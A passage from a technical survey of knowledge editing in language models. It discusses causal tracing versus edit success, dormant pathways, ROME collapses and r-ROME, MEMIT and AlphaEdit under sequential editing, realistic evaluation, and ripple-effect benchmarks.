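Causal tracing also cannot identify which weights produced a state. The vector at layer 15 is the sum of everything the layers up to that point have added, so restoring it restores all those contributions together. Tracing therefore gives direct evidence that a state carries the fact, but only indirect evidence that any particular matrix stores it.

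### The localized-association hypothesis

Based on these traces, Meng and colleagues proposed a mechanism for how the model stores facts. Each middle MLP layer receives a vector that represents the subject and returns properties of that subject. These outputs add up at the subject's last token, and attention in higher layers copies the sum to the end of the prompt. They call this the localized factual association hypothesis because it places a fact in a specific type of module, range of layers and token.

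"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" conjectures that any one of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. This would explain how editing a single layer can replace a fact whose recall normally depends on several.

To test the hypothesis, Meng and colleagues ran ROME at many combinations of layer and token in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the subject's last token. Generalization peaked at layer 18, while edits at earlier or later tokens generalized poorly, damaged other facts, or both. The best layers for editing were close to the layers where the traces peaked, and the researchers took this as confirmation that the MLP modules there store the facts.

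The two experiments agree, but both results are averages over many facts. Middle layers could be good places to edit any fact, wherever the model stores it. The editing test is also weaker if, as conjectured, a middle layer can store any fact. A successful edit at layer 18 would then show that the layer can store the new fact, but not that training had stored the old one there.

### Tracing and edit success, fact by fact

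Hase and colleagues looked at individual facts instead of averages. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, and that is where an editor should work, then edits to a given layer should succeed more often for facts with a large tracing effect at that layer.

They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly, traced each one through the MLP layers, and edited it at nine of the model's 28 layers. For the tracing effect they restored five adjacent layers at a time and recorded the share of the lost probability that came back. They measured edit success with a rewrite score:

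rewrite score = (P(edited object) after − P(edited object) before) / (1 − P(edited object) before)

A score of 1 means that the model assigns the edited object a probability of 1. Many of the facts had their largest tracing effects in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and its successor MEMIT edit successfully.

The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, and close to zero in most other layers. Hase and colleagues then ran a regression in which the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

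That comparison was a fairly weak test, however. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation within most layers for tracing to predict. After layer 28, the last layer, no attention remains to copy a change from the subject's last token to the end of the prompt, so a failed edit there is not evidence about where the fact is stored. Much of the 94.7% may reflect the difference between this layer and the others.

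The result held for ROME's paraphrase scores, which varied more. The layer explained only 27.9% of their variance, and tracing added 2.4 points. For the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, which should be the easiest to locate, tracing added 0.2 points. Hase and colleagues obtained similar results with GPT-2 XL, with zsRE questions, and with a different localization method that sets MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them.

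Perhaps inserting a new object is the wrong kind of edit to compare with tracing, because tracing concerns the original object and ROME is meant to produce a different one. Hase and colleagues therefore designed four variants of the editing problem, some closer to what tracing does, and applied four methods to each: ROME, MEMIT, and constrained fine-tuning of one layer or five. For ROME, the table gives the share of variance in rewrite scores explained by the layer, and how many percentage points tracing added to that share.

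| Editing problem | Goal of the edit | Explained by layer (ROME) | Added by tracing (ROME) | Most added by tracing, any method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make a false object likely | 94.7% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Produce the answer from the corrupted run | 29.4% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make the original object unlikely | 85.7% | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make the original object more likely | 88.0% | 0.0 | 1.1 |
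| Fact forcing | Produce the original object from a noisy subject | 42.2% | 0.3 | 3.2 |

Fact forcing is the editing task most similar to causal tracing, because it uses the same damaged input and is also meant to restore the correct answer. It has little practical use, but it showed the strongest link between tracing results and editing success when done with five-layer fine-tuning. Even in that case, always choosing an early-to-middle layer would work better than using the traces to choose one.

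The erasure result is the hardest to reconcile with the view that traces show where facts are stored. If they did, tracing should help someone stop a model from answering "Seattle", but with ROME and MEMIT it added essentially nothing.

### What the result rules out

These experiments show that even if a state carries a fact, its layer isn't necessarily the one to edit. They don't rule out that the states carry the fact. Hase and colleagues conclude that causal tracing and editing are suited to different questions, and they still think tracing is informative about where MLP representations contain factual information.

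Hase and colleagues often describe the layers with the largest tracing effects as the place where a fact is stored, but tracing restores activations, not weights. The data fit two explanations: those layers may not store the fact, or they may store it and an edit elsewhere works anyway.

Some of the 2022 findings still hold. ROME performs better on average at the subject's last token than at other tokens, and in experiments, editing MLP weights works better than editing attention weights. Hase and colleagues note that the token result is an average, and that comparing tokens fact by fact would be more convincing. Layer 6 also remains a reasonable default for GPT-J, because editing there scores well across many facts, regardless of their individual tracing results.

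Which layer is best to edit depends partly on the measure. To estimate essence drift, Hase and colleagues measured how much an edit lowered the probability the model assigned to earlier descriptions of the subject. Later layers generally did better on this measure, while earlier ones did better on most of the others. Including it in the average reduced the differences between layers and moved the best ones slightly towards the middle.

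The study covers short English prompts and two models of up to 6 billion parameters, and its authors warn that larger models may behave differently.

They also tentatively explain why edits work in the "wrong" layers. They write that "[m]any layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Because information accumulates from layer to layer, a strong enough change in one layer may override what five or ten others contribute.

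This is close to the conjecture that any middle layer could store any fact, but the two teams disagree about a piece of evidence for it. Both cite the same 2021 paper on BERT, an earlier language model. Meng and colleagues cite it as showing that layers can be swapped with minimal effect on behaviour, while Hase and colleagues cite it as evidence that arbitrary swaps greatly damage performance. If Hase and colleagues' reading is right, the layer at which information enters the residual stream should matter, and the success of edits across so many layers is harder to explain.

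### Recall through MLP layers and attention

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) tried to explain why facts could be edited where tracing had not found them. Their more detailed account of recall makes this result less puzzling. They studied how the answer gets from the subject to the end of the prompt, using about 1,200 CounterFact prompts for each of two models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

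They mainly used attention knockout, which stops one token from attending to others over a range of layers. When they blocked the last token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the model's answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which state the relation, reduced the probability by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. So information about the relation reaches the last token before information about the subject does.

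They then examined what the subject's state contains by the time attention copies from it. Projecting the state onto the vocabulary, as the logit lens does, gave words such as "Marvel", "Avenger" and "armor" for Iron Man. In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens at the subject's last position also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. In GPT-2 XL, zeroing the outputs of ten early MLP layers reduced this share by about 88%, while zeroing attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%.

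This is better evidence about storage than a trace, because it shows what the model loses when a group of layers contributes nothing. But it concerns the general set of words associated with a subject, and it points to a broad range of early layers instead of a few in the middle.

The specific answer mostly appears later. For 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer added a vector to the last token whose top-ranked word was the model's final answer. At least one MLP layer did so for 31.3%. Before attention extracted the answer, it ranked about 1,000th on average among some 50,000 tokens in the subject's hidden state. So in a typical case, that hidden state would link the Space Needle to many words, including "Seattle", and attention would use the relation to pick it out.

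Geva and colleagues also looked for links between subjects and answers in the weights of attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. They found a head whose weights mapped a subject token to the answer in about 30% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, these mappings were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45, and ROME does not change the weights of those heads.

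Under the localized-association hypothesis, attention only copies information. If Geva and colleagues are right, attention heads also store some of the knowledge, and the part stored in MLP layers extends well before the middle of the model. Both findings rely on projecting internal vectors or weights onto the vocabulary, an approximate method that is least reliable in early layers.

Their account also suggests why the choice of layer to edit can matter so little. An edit at the subject's last token adds a signal for "Paris" to the residual stream, and later attention layers can copy that signal to the end of the prompt regardless of which MLP layer added it. In the experiments by Hase and colleagues, edits to layer 25 of GPT-J still had an average rewrite score above 96%, although only three layers of attention remained to carry the change.

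### Edits through directions the model does not use

An edit can also succeed in a layer that contributed nothing to the original answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* gives a mathematical reason based on the shape of the edited matrix, W_proj. In GPT-2 XL, this matrix turns 6,400 numbers into 1,600, so at least 4,800 independent directions in its input have no effect on its output, even though input vectors for different subjects may differ along them.

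An edit can make a matrix respond to a direction it previously discarded. For example, let W = (0, 1), which returns the second coordinate of a key and discards the first. Suppose the Space Needle has the key (1, 0) and another tower has the key (0, 1). W returns 0 for the Space Needle, so this layer adds nothing to the model's answer about it. Adding the update (1, 0) gives W' = (1, 1), which returns 1 for the Space Needle and still returns 1 for the other tower. The edit changed only the Space Needle's output, but the original matrix had stored nothing about the Space Needle to replace.

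In the paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda call this kind of route a dormant pathway. They first demonstrated one by changing activations instead of weights. They took two prompts about different subjects, such as the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and searched an MLP layer's hidden vector for a single direction along which a swap would make the model give the other subject's city. They found such directions, but the effect disappeared when they kept only the part of the direction that W_proj passes on. Swapping the whole hidden vector also had almost no effect, which is hard to explain if that layer was supplying the city.

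They then connected this to ROME. For each of a set of CounterFact edits in GPT-2 XL, they constructed an intervention on one direction of the hidden vector to imitate the edit as closely as possible. The intervention and the edit had very similar effects in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the part of the direction that the original W_proj discards, all the rewrite scores fell below 0.001, so the imitation depended almost entirely on that part.

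Alternatively, the layer may hold the fact in two components that normally cancel each other out, and the intervention disturbs the balance. The authors consider this less likely because of their results on a different task, identifying the indirect object of a sentence. There they found effective directions even after replacing the MLP weights with random numbers, which contain no learned information about the task.

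They don't regard a dormant pathway as a defect in an edit, since editing is meant to change the model, but they think it is a mistake to conclude from a successful edit that the layer had stored the fact. This directly addresses the puzzle that Hase and colleagues left open, but the match with ROME was closest in layers 20 to 35, a range that excludes layer 18, where ROME usually edits GPT-2 XL. The experiments also measured only whether the edited object became more likely and how much the edit disturbed the layer's overall output. They did not test paraphrases or related facts, so the result doesn't show that edits through dormant pathways generalize as well as ROME does at its best layer.

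### Whether a successful edit is evidence of storage

Meng and colleagues compared layers using only one editing method, ROME, so a layer with low scores might still hold the fact but be poorly suited to that method. Wang and Veitch (2025) show how misleading such a comparison can be in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, using truthfulness as their example instead of a single fact. Earlier work had used probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, to pick 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, then made the model's answers more truthful by adding a fixed vector to the output of each of these heads.

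When Wang and Veitch added fixed vectors to 16 randomly chosen heads, as they had with the selected heads, the answers usually became no more truthful, and the difference from the selected heads was statistically very clear. But when they instead optimized the edits for each set of heads, the random sets often did as well as the selected ones, and about as well as optimizing the attention output weights in every layer.

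They also tested 24 heads one at a time. Five were as effective alone, and none of the five had scored well on the probes. If several heads can each control the behaviour, controlling it through one of them cannot show that it is located there.

Truthfulness is a broad tendency that many parts of a model might shift. A fact about one tower could be more localized, so the result may not apply to ROME. Still, given that result, ROME's peak at layer 18 would be better evidence that the fact is stored there if even the best possible edit at each other layer did worse, not just ROME's edit.

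The Mamba experiments described earlier are a closer parallel because they used ROME's formula to edit facts. Those edits scored well in a model without MLP layers, so this kind of edit evidently does not require one, although the choice of matrix and layer still affected how well an edit generalized.

The knowledge neuron thesis is a more specific version of the idea that particular MLP weights store facts. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) traces it to the 2020 work on MLP layers as key-value memories, in which keys responded to patterns in text. Dai and colleagues coined the term "knowledge neuron" in 2022 and proposed that these keys and values also store facts, such as Ottawa being the capital of Canada. The 2024 paper calls this claim ambitious. A neuron that responds to a pattern of words may help to produce a correct sentence without representing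 the fact that the sentence states.

In 2022, Meng and colleagues tested an editor based on knowledge neurons. It uses gradients to select the neurons that most affect an answer and changes the matching rows of the MLP matrix. Its edits to GPT-2 XL passed 28.7% of the efficacy cases, compared with 22.2% for the unedited model. This counts against the method as an editor, but if successful edits are weak evidence of where a fact is stored, so are failed ones, because the method may have made the wrong change to the right rows.

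### Localization in recent work

Later studies have found the same pattern as the 2022 traces. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies causal tracing to four models, including masked diffusion models, which fill in masked positions in a text instead of always predicting the next word. In all four, one group of important states was at the subject's last token in the early to middle layers, where MLP outputs had most of the effect. The other was at the answer position in the upper layers, where attention had most of the effect. Evidence that these states carry factual information during recall now comes from several kinds of model.

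Researchers also still use tracing to decide where to edit. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeats the 2022 traces on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, and edits layers 3 to 10, where the effects of freezing the MLP outputs and freezing the attention outputs differed most. It also compares other bands of layers before settling on this one. Using average traces to choose one band for all facts is more modest than using traces to choose a layer for each fact, which is the practice that the results of Hase and colleagues mainly count against.

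The traced location of a single fact may change with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) presents a tool for exploring and editing stored facts, and uses it to trace the Eiffel Tower's location with three prompts. The trace pointed to layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". The paper reports similar shifts for other facts, but presents these as illustrations, not as a systematic test.

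Two of those prompts begin with "The Eiffel Tower". In a GPT-style model, the states and MLP outputs up to the end of the name are therefore identical in the two clean runs. If both traces concern the subject's tokens, the shift from layer 16 to layer 20 must come from the noise or from how the rest of the sentence uses those states. It cannot come from a difference in the weights that store the fact, because they are the same for both prompts.

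The dispute is now mainly about storage. Removing early MLP outputs removes many related words from a subject's hidden state, which is good evidence that those layers contribute knowledge about the subject. None of these experiments identifies a set of weights whose removal would leave a model unable to give the Space Needle's city but still able to give its height and architect. Without such a test, a successful ROME edit shows that changing the chosen layer can change the answer, but not whether that layer stored "Seattle" before the edit.

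## Making many edits to the same model

Most of the scores reported so far come from single edits. The researchers changed one fact, tested the model, restored the original weights and moved on to the next fact. Anyone who wants to keep a model up to date has to leave the changes in place, so each new edit changes weights that earlier edits have already altered.

In batch editing, a method computes one weight change for many facts. In sequential editing, it edits one fact or a small batch, then computes the next change from the edited model. Sequential editing is harder because later edits can undo earlier ones. Most keys barely overlap, so each edit usually shifts the results of earlier edits only slightly, but these shifts add up over thousands of edits.

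In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) applied ROME repeatedly to GPT-J. ROME worked well for the first 10 CounterFact edits but had begun to degrade by 32. After 10,000 edits, efficacy, generalization and specificity were all between 50.2% and 50.4%. Scores this close to 50% are a sign that the edits ruined the model, because each measure compares the probabilities of two objects, and a model that can no longer tell them apart passes about half the cases.

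### Single edits that ruin a model

A single ROME edit can badly damage a model's ability to predict ordinary text. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) made each CounterFact edit separately and measured the edited model's perplexity on 50 ordinary sentences. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to each token, so it is higher when the model predicts the text worse. The unedited models scored between 37 and 68, and the researchers counted anything above 1,000 as a collapse. Of the 21,919 edits, 77 caused a collapse in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama-2-7B.

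In the worst case, editing raised GPT-J's perplexity from 50 to 184,391. Its accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, fell from 75.4% to 51.9%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Fewer than 0.4% of edits did this, too few to affect an average score, and the usual check for side effects, which tests the model on an unrelated question, could miss them. One edit changed the manufacturer of Motion, an Apple product, to Microsoft and raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity above 6,000, but it passed the check. Another changed Vanderbilt University's location to Toronto and failed the check, although the model's perplexity stayed normal.

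In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject in these cases was usually a single common word at the start of the prompt, such as "Minecraft" or "Canada".

### Mismatched keys and r-ROME

In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta and colleagues traced such collapses to the mismatch mentioned earlier between ROME's formula and its released code. In two places, the code uses k°, the key from the prompt alone, instead of the averaged key k\*:

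ΔW = (v\* − Wk°)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk°)

The edited matrix still returns v\* for k°, so the edit works on its own prompt. But the denominator now depends on the overlap between two different keys, and a small overlap makes the update very large.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) independently identified and measured the same mismatch in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 9.60 for normal edits and 0.04 for edits that caused a collapse. The smaller denominator makes the update 240 times larger, so even keys that barely overlap with the edited one get a large shift.

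The two keys differ most when the subject is the first token. In a GPT-style model, the first token can attend only to itself, and GPT-2 XL and GPT-J give it a key very unlike those of later tokens. Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral avoid the problem because their tokenizers put a special token at the start of every input. When the researchers removed that token, these models collapsed too. The researchers do not explain the 21 cases in unmodified Llama-2-7B, where the subjects instead end in a period, as in "Call Cobbs, Jr."

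The fix, which Gupta and colleagues call r-ROME, is to use k\* everywhere. It lowered the highest perplexity from 26,085 to 71 among the edits that had caused GPT-2 XL to collapse. However, most of those edits then failed. Efficacy was 5.2% in GPT-2 XL and 30.6% in GPT-J, because a subject at the start of a prompt still has a key far from k\*. Putting random text before the test prompt raised efficacy to 100% in both models, but only 16.9% and 32.9% of the paraphrase cases passed.

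r-ROME also makes long sequences of edits possible. After 5,000 edits to GPT-J, one at a time, the original code scored 62.4% for efficacy, 59.1% for generalization and 52.1% for specificity. r-ROME scored 97.9%, 96.2% and 59.5%.

The model still deteriorated. Its specificity score was lower than the 80.6% r-ROME had scored on the same records when each edit started from a fresh model. On the neighbourhood prompts, the correct answer's average lead over the edited object shrank from 26 percentage points to 0.16. Gupta and colleagues regard this gradual decline as an inherent limitation of ROME.

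### MEMIT and batch editing

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues designed MEMIT to insert thousands of facts at once. ROME requires the matrix to return exactly the right value for one key. MEMIT drops this requirement and minimizes the total squared error over the stored and new facts together. In *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, Gupta and colleagues treat this as the main difference between the two methods' objectives.

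From here on, let K hold only the new facts' keys and V their target values, one column per fact. R = V − WK is then the change each output needs, and C still describes the keys of ordinary text. The derivation follows ROME's and gives

ΔW (C + KKᵀ) = RKᵀ

so

ΔW = RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

The term KKᵀ accounts for overlaps among the new keys. The update's rank generally equals the number of facts in the batch. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* points out that this leaves evidence of the edits in the weights (covered in a later section).

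In the two-by-two example from earlier, ROME changed the output for the key (1, 1) from (1, 1) to (1, −1), exactly as intended. With its softer requirement, MEMIT's formula changes the output to about (1, −0.11), which is 56% of the way, but the squared error on the five ordinary keys is about 1, compared with 3.2 for ROME.

The scale of C affects MEMIT's edits but not ROME's, because a constant factor in C cancels out of ROME's formula. For MEMIT, Meng and colleagues multiply the average of kkᵀ by a number λ, typically 15,000, which gives ordinary text the same weight as 15,000 keys. A larger λ protects ordinary text better but weakens the edits.

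MEMIT also divides the work among several layers, because smaller changes to each matrix should do less damage. In GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8, the range where causal tracing gave MLP outputs the most influence:

1. For each fact, gradient descent finds a vector z to replace the subject's last-token state after layer 8, so that the model gives the new object.
2. At layer 3, MEMIT divides the difference between z and the current state by six, the number of layers left to edit. It then uses the formula to make that layer add this share.
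3. It runs the model again, because the edit has changed the inputs to the layers above. Layer 4 gets a fifth of the remaining difference, layer 5 a quarter, and so on until layer 8 gets whatever is left.

MEMIT protects the outputs for ordinary text only on average, and it assumes that a random sample of keys represents everything the model has stored. Meng and colleagues excluded conflicting requests, such as two different cities for the Space Needle. But the key depends on the subject, not the relation, so a new city and a new architect for the Space Needle would have the same key in one batch, and the formula would blend their values.

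The table shows the results of 10,000 CounterFact edits. GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, is larger than the models used in almost all other experiments on these methods.

| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | No edit | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| GPT-J | Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
| GPT-J | MEND | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J | ROME, one edit at a time | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
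| GPT-J | MEMIT, one batch | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| GPT-NeoX | No edit | 16.8 | 18.3 | 81.6 |
| GPT-NeoX | MEMIT, one batch | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 |

Fine-tuning scored slightly higher than MEMIT on efficacy, but the fine-tuned model could no longer write normal text. MEND left the model almost unchanged. For small numbers of edits, ROME generalized better than MEMIT, probably because ROME enforces each edit as an exact constraint.

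This comparison favours MEMIT, which solved for all the facts together while ROME handled them one by one. When Yang and colleagues used MEMIT on Llama-3-8B in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, it worked best with all the facts in one batch and got sharply worse as the batches got smaller. When they split 100 facts into five batches, the first batch's success rate started high but fell sharply as they added the others. Later batches also had lower success rates from the start.

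*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports a similar decline when MEMIT edits GPT-J one fact at a time, with specificity falling continuously over 2,000 edits. But ROME forgot almost three times as many of its earlier edits as MEMIT did.

### AlphaEdit and unused directions

AlphaEdit (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) is designed for sequential editing. It starts from the idea that the keys of preserved facts leave some directions of the key space unused. An update of any size that responds only to those directions would leave the preserved facts unchanged.

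To find these directions, AlphaEdit computes the eigenvectors of C. Each eigenvector is a direction, and its eigenvalue measures how much ordinary keys use it. The method keeps the eigenvectors with eigenvalues of at most 0.01 as the columns of a matrix U and forms the projection P = UUᵀ. Multiplying a key by P removes everything except its part along the kept directions. If K₀ holds the preserved keys and PK₀ = 0, then for any matrix M

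(W + MP)K₀ = WK₀

With the preserved facts protected in this way, AlphaEdit can leave their error out of the objective. It minimizes the error on the new facts, plus the size of the update, plus the change in output for K_p, the keys of facts edited earlier. The solution is

ΔW = RKᵀP(K_pK_pᵀP + KKᵀP + I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix.

AlphaEdit's guarantee is exact only if some directions are completely unused. But ROME's formula needs C to be invertible, which means there are no unused directions. A strict version of AlphaEdit would then have P = 0 and could not edit anything. The cutoff of 0.01 avoids this by including directions that ordinary text uses slightly. ROME and MEMIT already favour little-used directions through the inverse in their formulas, while AlphaEdit strictly limits edits to them. AlphaEdit also uses a Wikipedia sample to represent the preserved facts, so the guarantee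 doesn't cover a fact whose key the sample represents poorly.

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 sequential CounterFact edits in batches of 100:

| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | No edit | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
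| GPT-J | No edit | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 57.5 | 54.2 | 52.1 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 |

AlphaEdit had the best scores on both models, though on GPT-J its advantage over MEMIT was mostly in specificity. Llama-3-8B also kept its performance on six general language tasks through 3,000 AlphaEdit edits, while its scores with the other methods were approaching zero after 2,000. However, the ROME baseline may be too weak. Its scores on GPT-J resemble those of the faulty original code, whereas r-ROME still had 97.9% efficacy after 5,000 edits.

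Specificity on Llama-3-8B fell by more than 21 points despite the projection, so the guarantee evidently does not cover many of the neighbouring facts that CounterFact tests. AlphaEdit's edits can also fail when other text accompanies the prompt (see a later section).

### Results when the model writes its own answers

Yang and colleagues built a more realistic test, QAEdit, from 19,249 questions in three established question-answering datasets. They edited Llama-2-7b-chat only on questions it had answered wrongly, and restored the original weights after each edit. Six methods corrected an average of 38.5% of these errors, compared with the roughly 96% typical of earlier evaluations. The corrected version of ROME reached 58.5%, and MEMIT reached 55.2%.

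To find out what had inflated the earlier scores, they edited Llama-3-8B using 3,000 of these questions and replaced the usual test conditions with realistic ones. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above.

| Test conditions | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 98.5 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| Instructions added to the prompt | 93.0 | 90.7 | 93.7 |
| Model continues from its own words, not the correct answer | 85.1 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
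| Another model judges the answer | 78.3 | 70.4 | 75.1 |
| Model stops on its own | 55.6 | 52.9 | 52.8 |

The third row removes teacher forcing, which had raised ROME's score by 7.9 points. Cutting the output to the length of the correct answer had raised it more, by 22.7 points, because edited models often gave the right answer and then kept writing. After one edit, a model named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics, as intended, but then kept repeating his name.

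After 1,000 edits made one at a time, corrected ROME answered 0.1% of the edited questions correctly on each of three models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and MEMIT answered at most 0.2%. Fine-tuning answered 22.9% to 53.1% correctly but destroyed most of the models' other knowledge, scoring between 0.4% and 20.4% on unrelated questions used to check for side effects. GRACE, which stores edits outside the original weights, preserved all the answers to those unrelated questions but got at most 2.2% of the edited ones right.

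ROME's result is hard to reconcile with r-ROME's success after 5,000 edits to GPT-J. The stricter scoring can't be the only reason, because ROME scored just 3.4% to 11.4% after the 1,000 edits even on the usual test. The edits in the GPT-J experiment also passed by a wide margin on average, with the edited object leading the original by 72 percentage points. The choice of model may matter a great deal. In the AlphaEdit experiments, MEMIT's efficacy after 2,000 edits was 98.6% on GPT-J but 65.7% on Llama-3-8B. This suggests that results from GPT-J can make sequential editing look more reliable than it is on newer models.

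### AlphaEdit at 10,000 edits

Yang and colleagues did not test AlphaEdit. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the original experiments and closely matched the efficacy, generalization and specificity scores at 2,000 edits. They matched the results less well for text written by the edited models, which was often incoherent, partly because of a fault in the released code for generating text. Replacing that code improved the unedited models' scores for written text, but the edited models still wrote incoherently, and the researchers could not establish whether the editing was responsible.

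Suresh and Hariharan also tested newer models. AlphaEdit reached 99.8% efficacy on Qwen2.5-3B but only 45.3% on Gemma-2-2B. They suggest the likely cause is that Gemma-2 normalizes the MLP layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, while these methods rely on there being no nonlinear step at that point. Phi-3 scored 48.9%, but it had scored 46.4% before any edit, so the test may not have worked properly on that model.

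They then continued to 10,000 sequential edits. Each cell gives efficacy first and specificity second.

| Model | No edit | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.2 / 87.1 | 97.5 / 66.5 | 48.2 / 46.7 | 47.5 / 44.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 7.8 / 89.5 | 99.3 / 69.0 | 49.0 / 49.5 | 69.4 / 52.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1 / 78.1 | 99.5 / 66.1 | 49.2 / 51.3 | 48.5 / 51.8 |
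| GPT-J | 15.7 / 83.4 | 99.8 / 75.7 | 48.3 / 51.4 | 97.8 / 62.2 |

After 5,000 edits, all four models scored at about chance level. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the edits may have used up the directions available to AlphaEdit. That would not explain why GPT-J recovered almost completely by 10,000 edits. Its scores on general language tasks had meanwhile declined only gradually. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or a fault in the evaluation. The 5,000-edit results are therefore doubtful, at least for GPT-J, but Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-2 XL were still at chance level after 10,000 edits.

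Llama-3-8B, the strongest of the four models before editing, also lost much of its general ability. Its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 after 10,000 edits. Its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1, mostly after about 5,000 edits. Its score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones that sound unsafe, also dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits.

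## Which other facts should change with an edited one

Suppose someone edits a model to answer Lyon instead of Paris when prompted for the capital of France. The tests described so far check whether the model gives the new answer in several wordings and whether facts about other subjects stay the same. "The capital of France is" and "France's capital city is" test generalization because both are prompts for the same triple, (France, capital, Lyon). But other facts depend on the capital too. For example, the river that runs through the French capital would now be the Rhône instead of the Seine.

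Researchers call the changes that an edit should cause in other facts its ripple effect. An edit propagates if the model makes those changes, which requires combining the edited fact with others the model already has. Answering a paraphrased question about the edited fact doesn't require this step.

| Effect of the edit to Lyon | Examples |
|---|---|
| Must change | The country whose capital is Lyon; the capital of the country where Bordeaux lies; the river that runs through the French capital |
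| Must stay the same | The currency of France; the city where the Eiffel Tower stands; the capital of Germany |
| Undetermined | Where the French president lives; when Lyon became the capital; whether parliament still meets in Paris |

The last group is undetermined because the edit includes no information about how or when Lyon became the capital. A government could move its capital and leave the president's residence where it was.

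### Six tests of propagation

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, introduced the RippleEdits benchmark. They took 2,000 recently added facts, 1,000 random facts and 1,000 facts about popular subjects from Wikidata, a public database of triples. They inserted the recent facts as they were and replaced the objects of the others with false ones of the right type. They used hand-written rules to work out which related facts should change.

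The table illustrates five of their tests with the running example. The scores are for ROME on GPT-2 XL, averaged over the three groups of facts. The exception is the alias score, which is the lowest for any model and method.

| Test | Example | Expected answer | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Which country has Lyon as its capital? | France | 26.5 |
| Compositionality I (a fact about the new object) | Which river runs through the capital of France? | The Rhône | 37.9 |
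| Compositionality II (a fact that leads to the subject) | What is the capital of the country where Bordeaux lies? | Lyon | 37.7 |
| Subject aliasing | What is the capital of the French Republic? | Lyon | At least 86.8 |
| Relation specificity | What is the currency of France? | The euro | 37.6 |

The sixth test, preservation, applies to relations that can have several objects. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, the model should still identify Tyka Nelson as his sister.

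Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked on the edit prompt, and only questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit. An edit that left the subject's other facts alone would score 100% for relation specificity. ROME scored 37.6%, so GPT-2 XL lost most of its correct answers to other questions about the edited subject. CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts can't detect this damage because they ask about different subjects. The damage fits ROME's design, which uses the same key for a subject whatever the relation.

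Popular subjects were harder to edit consistently. On GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% on logical generalization for random facts but 5.5% for facts about popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because popular subjects have more facts connected to them. Among models ranging from GPT-2 Medium to GPT-NeoX, larger ones did better on average.

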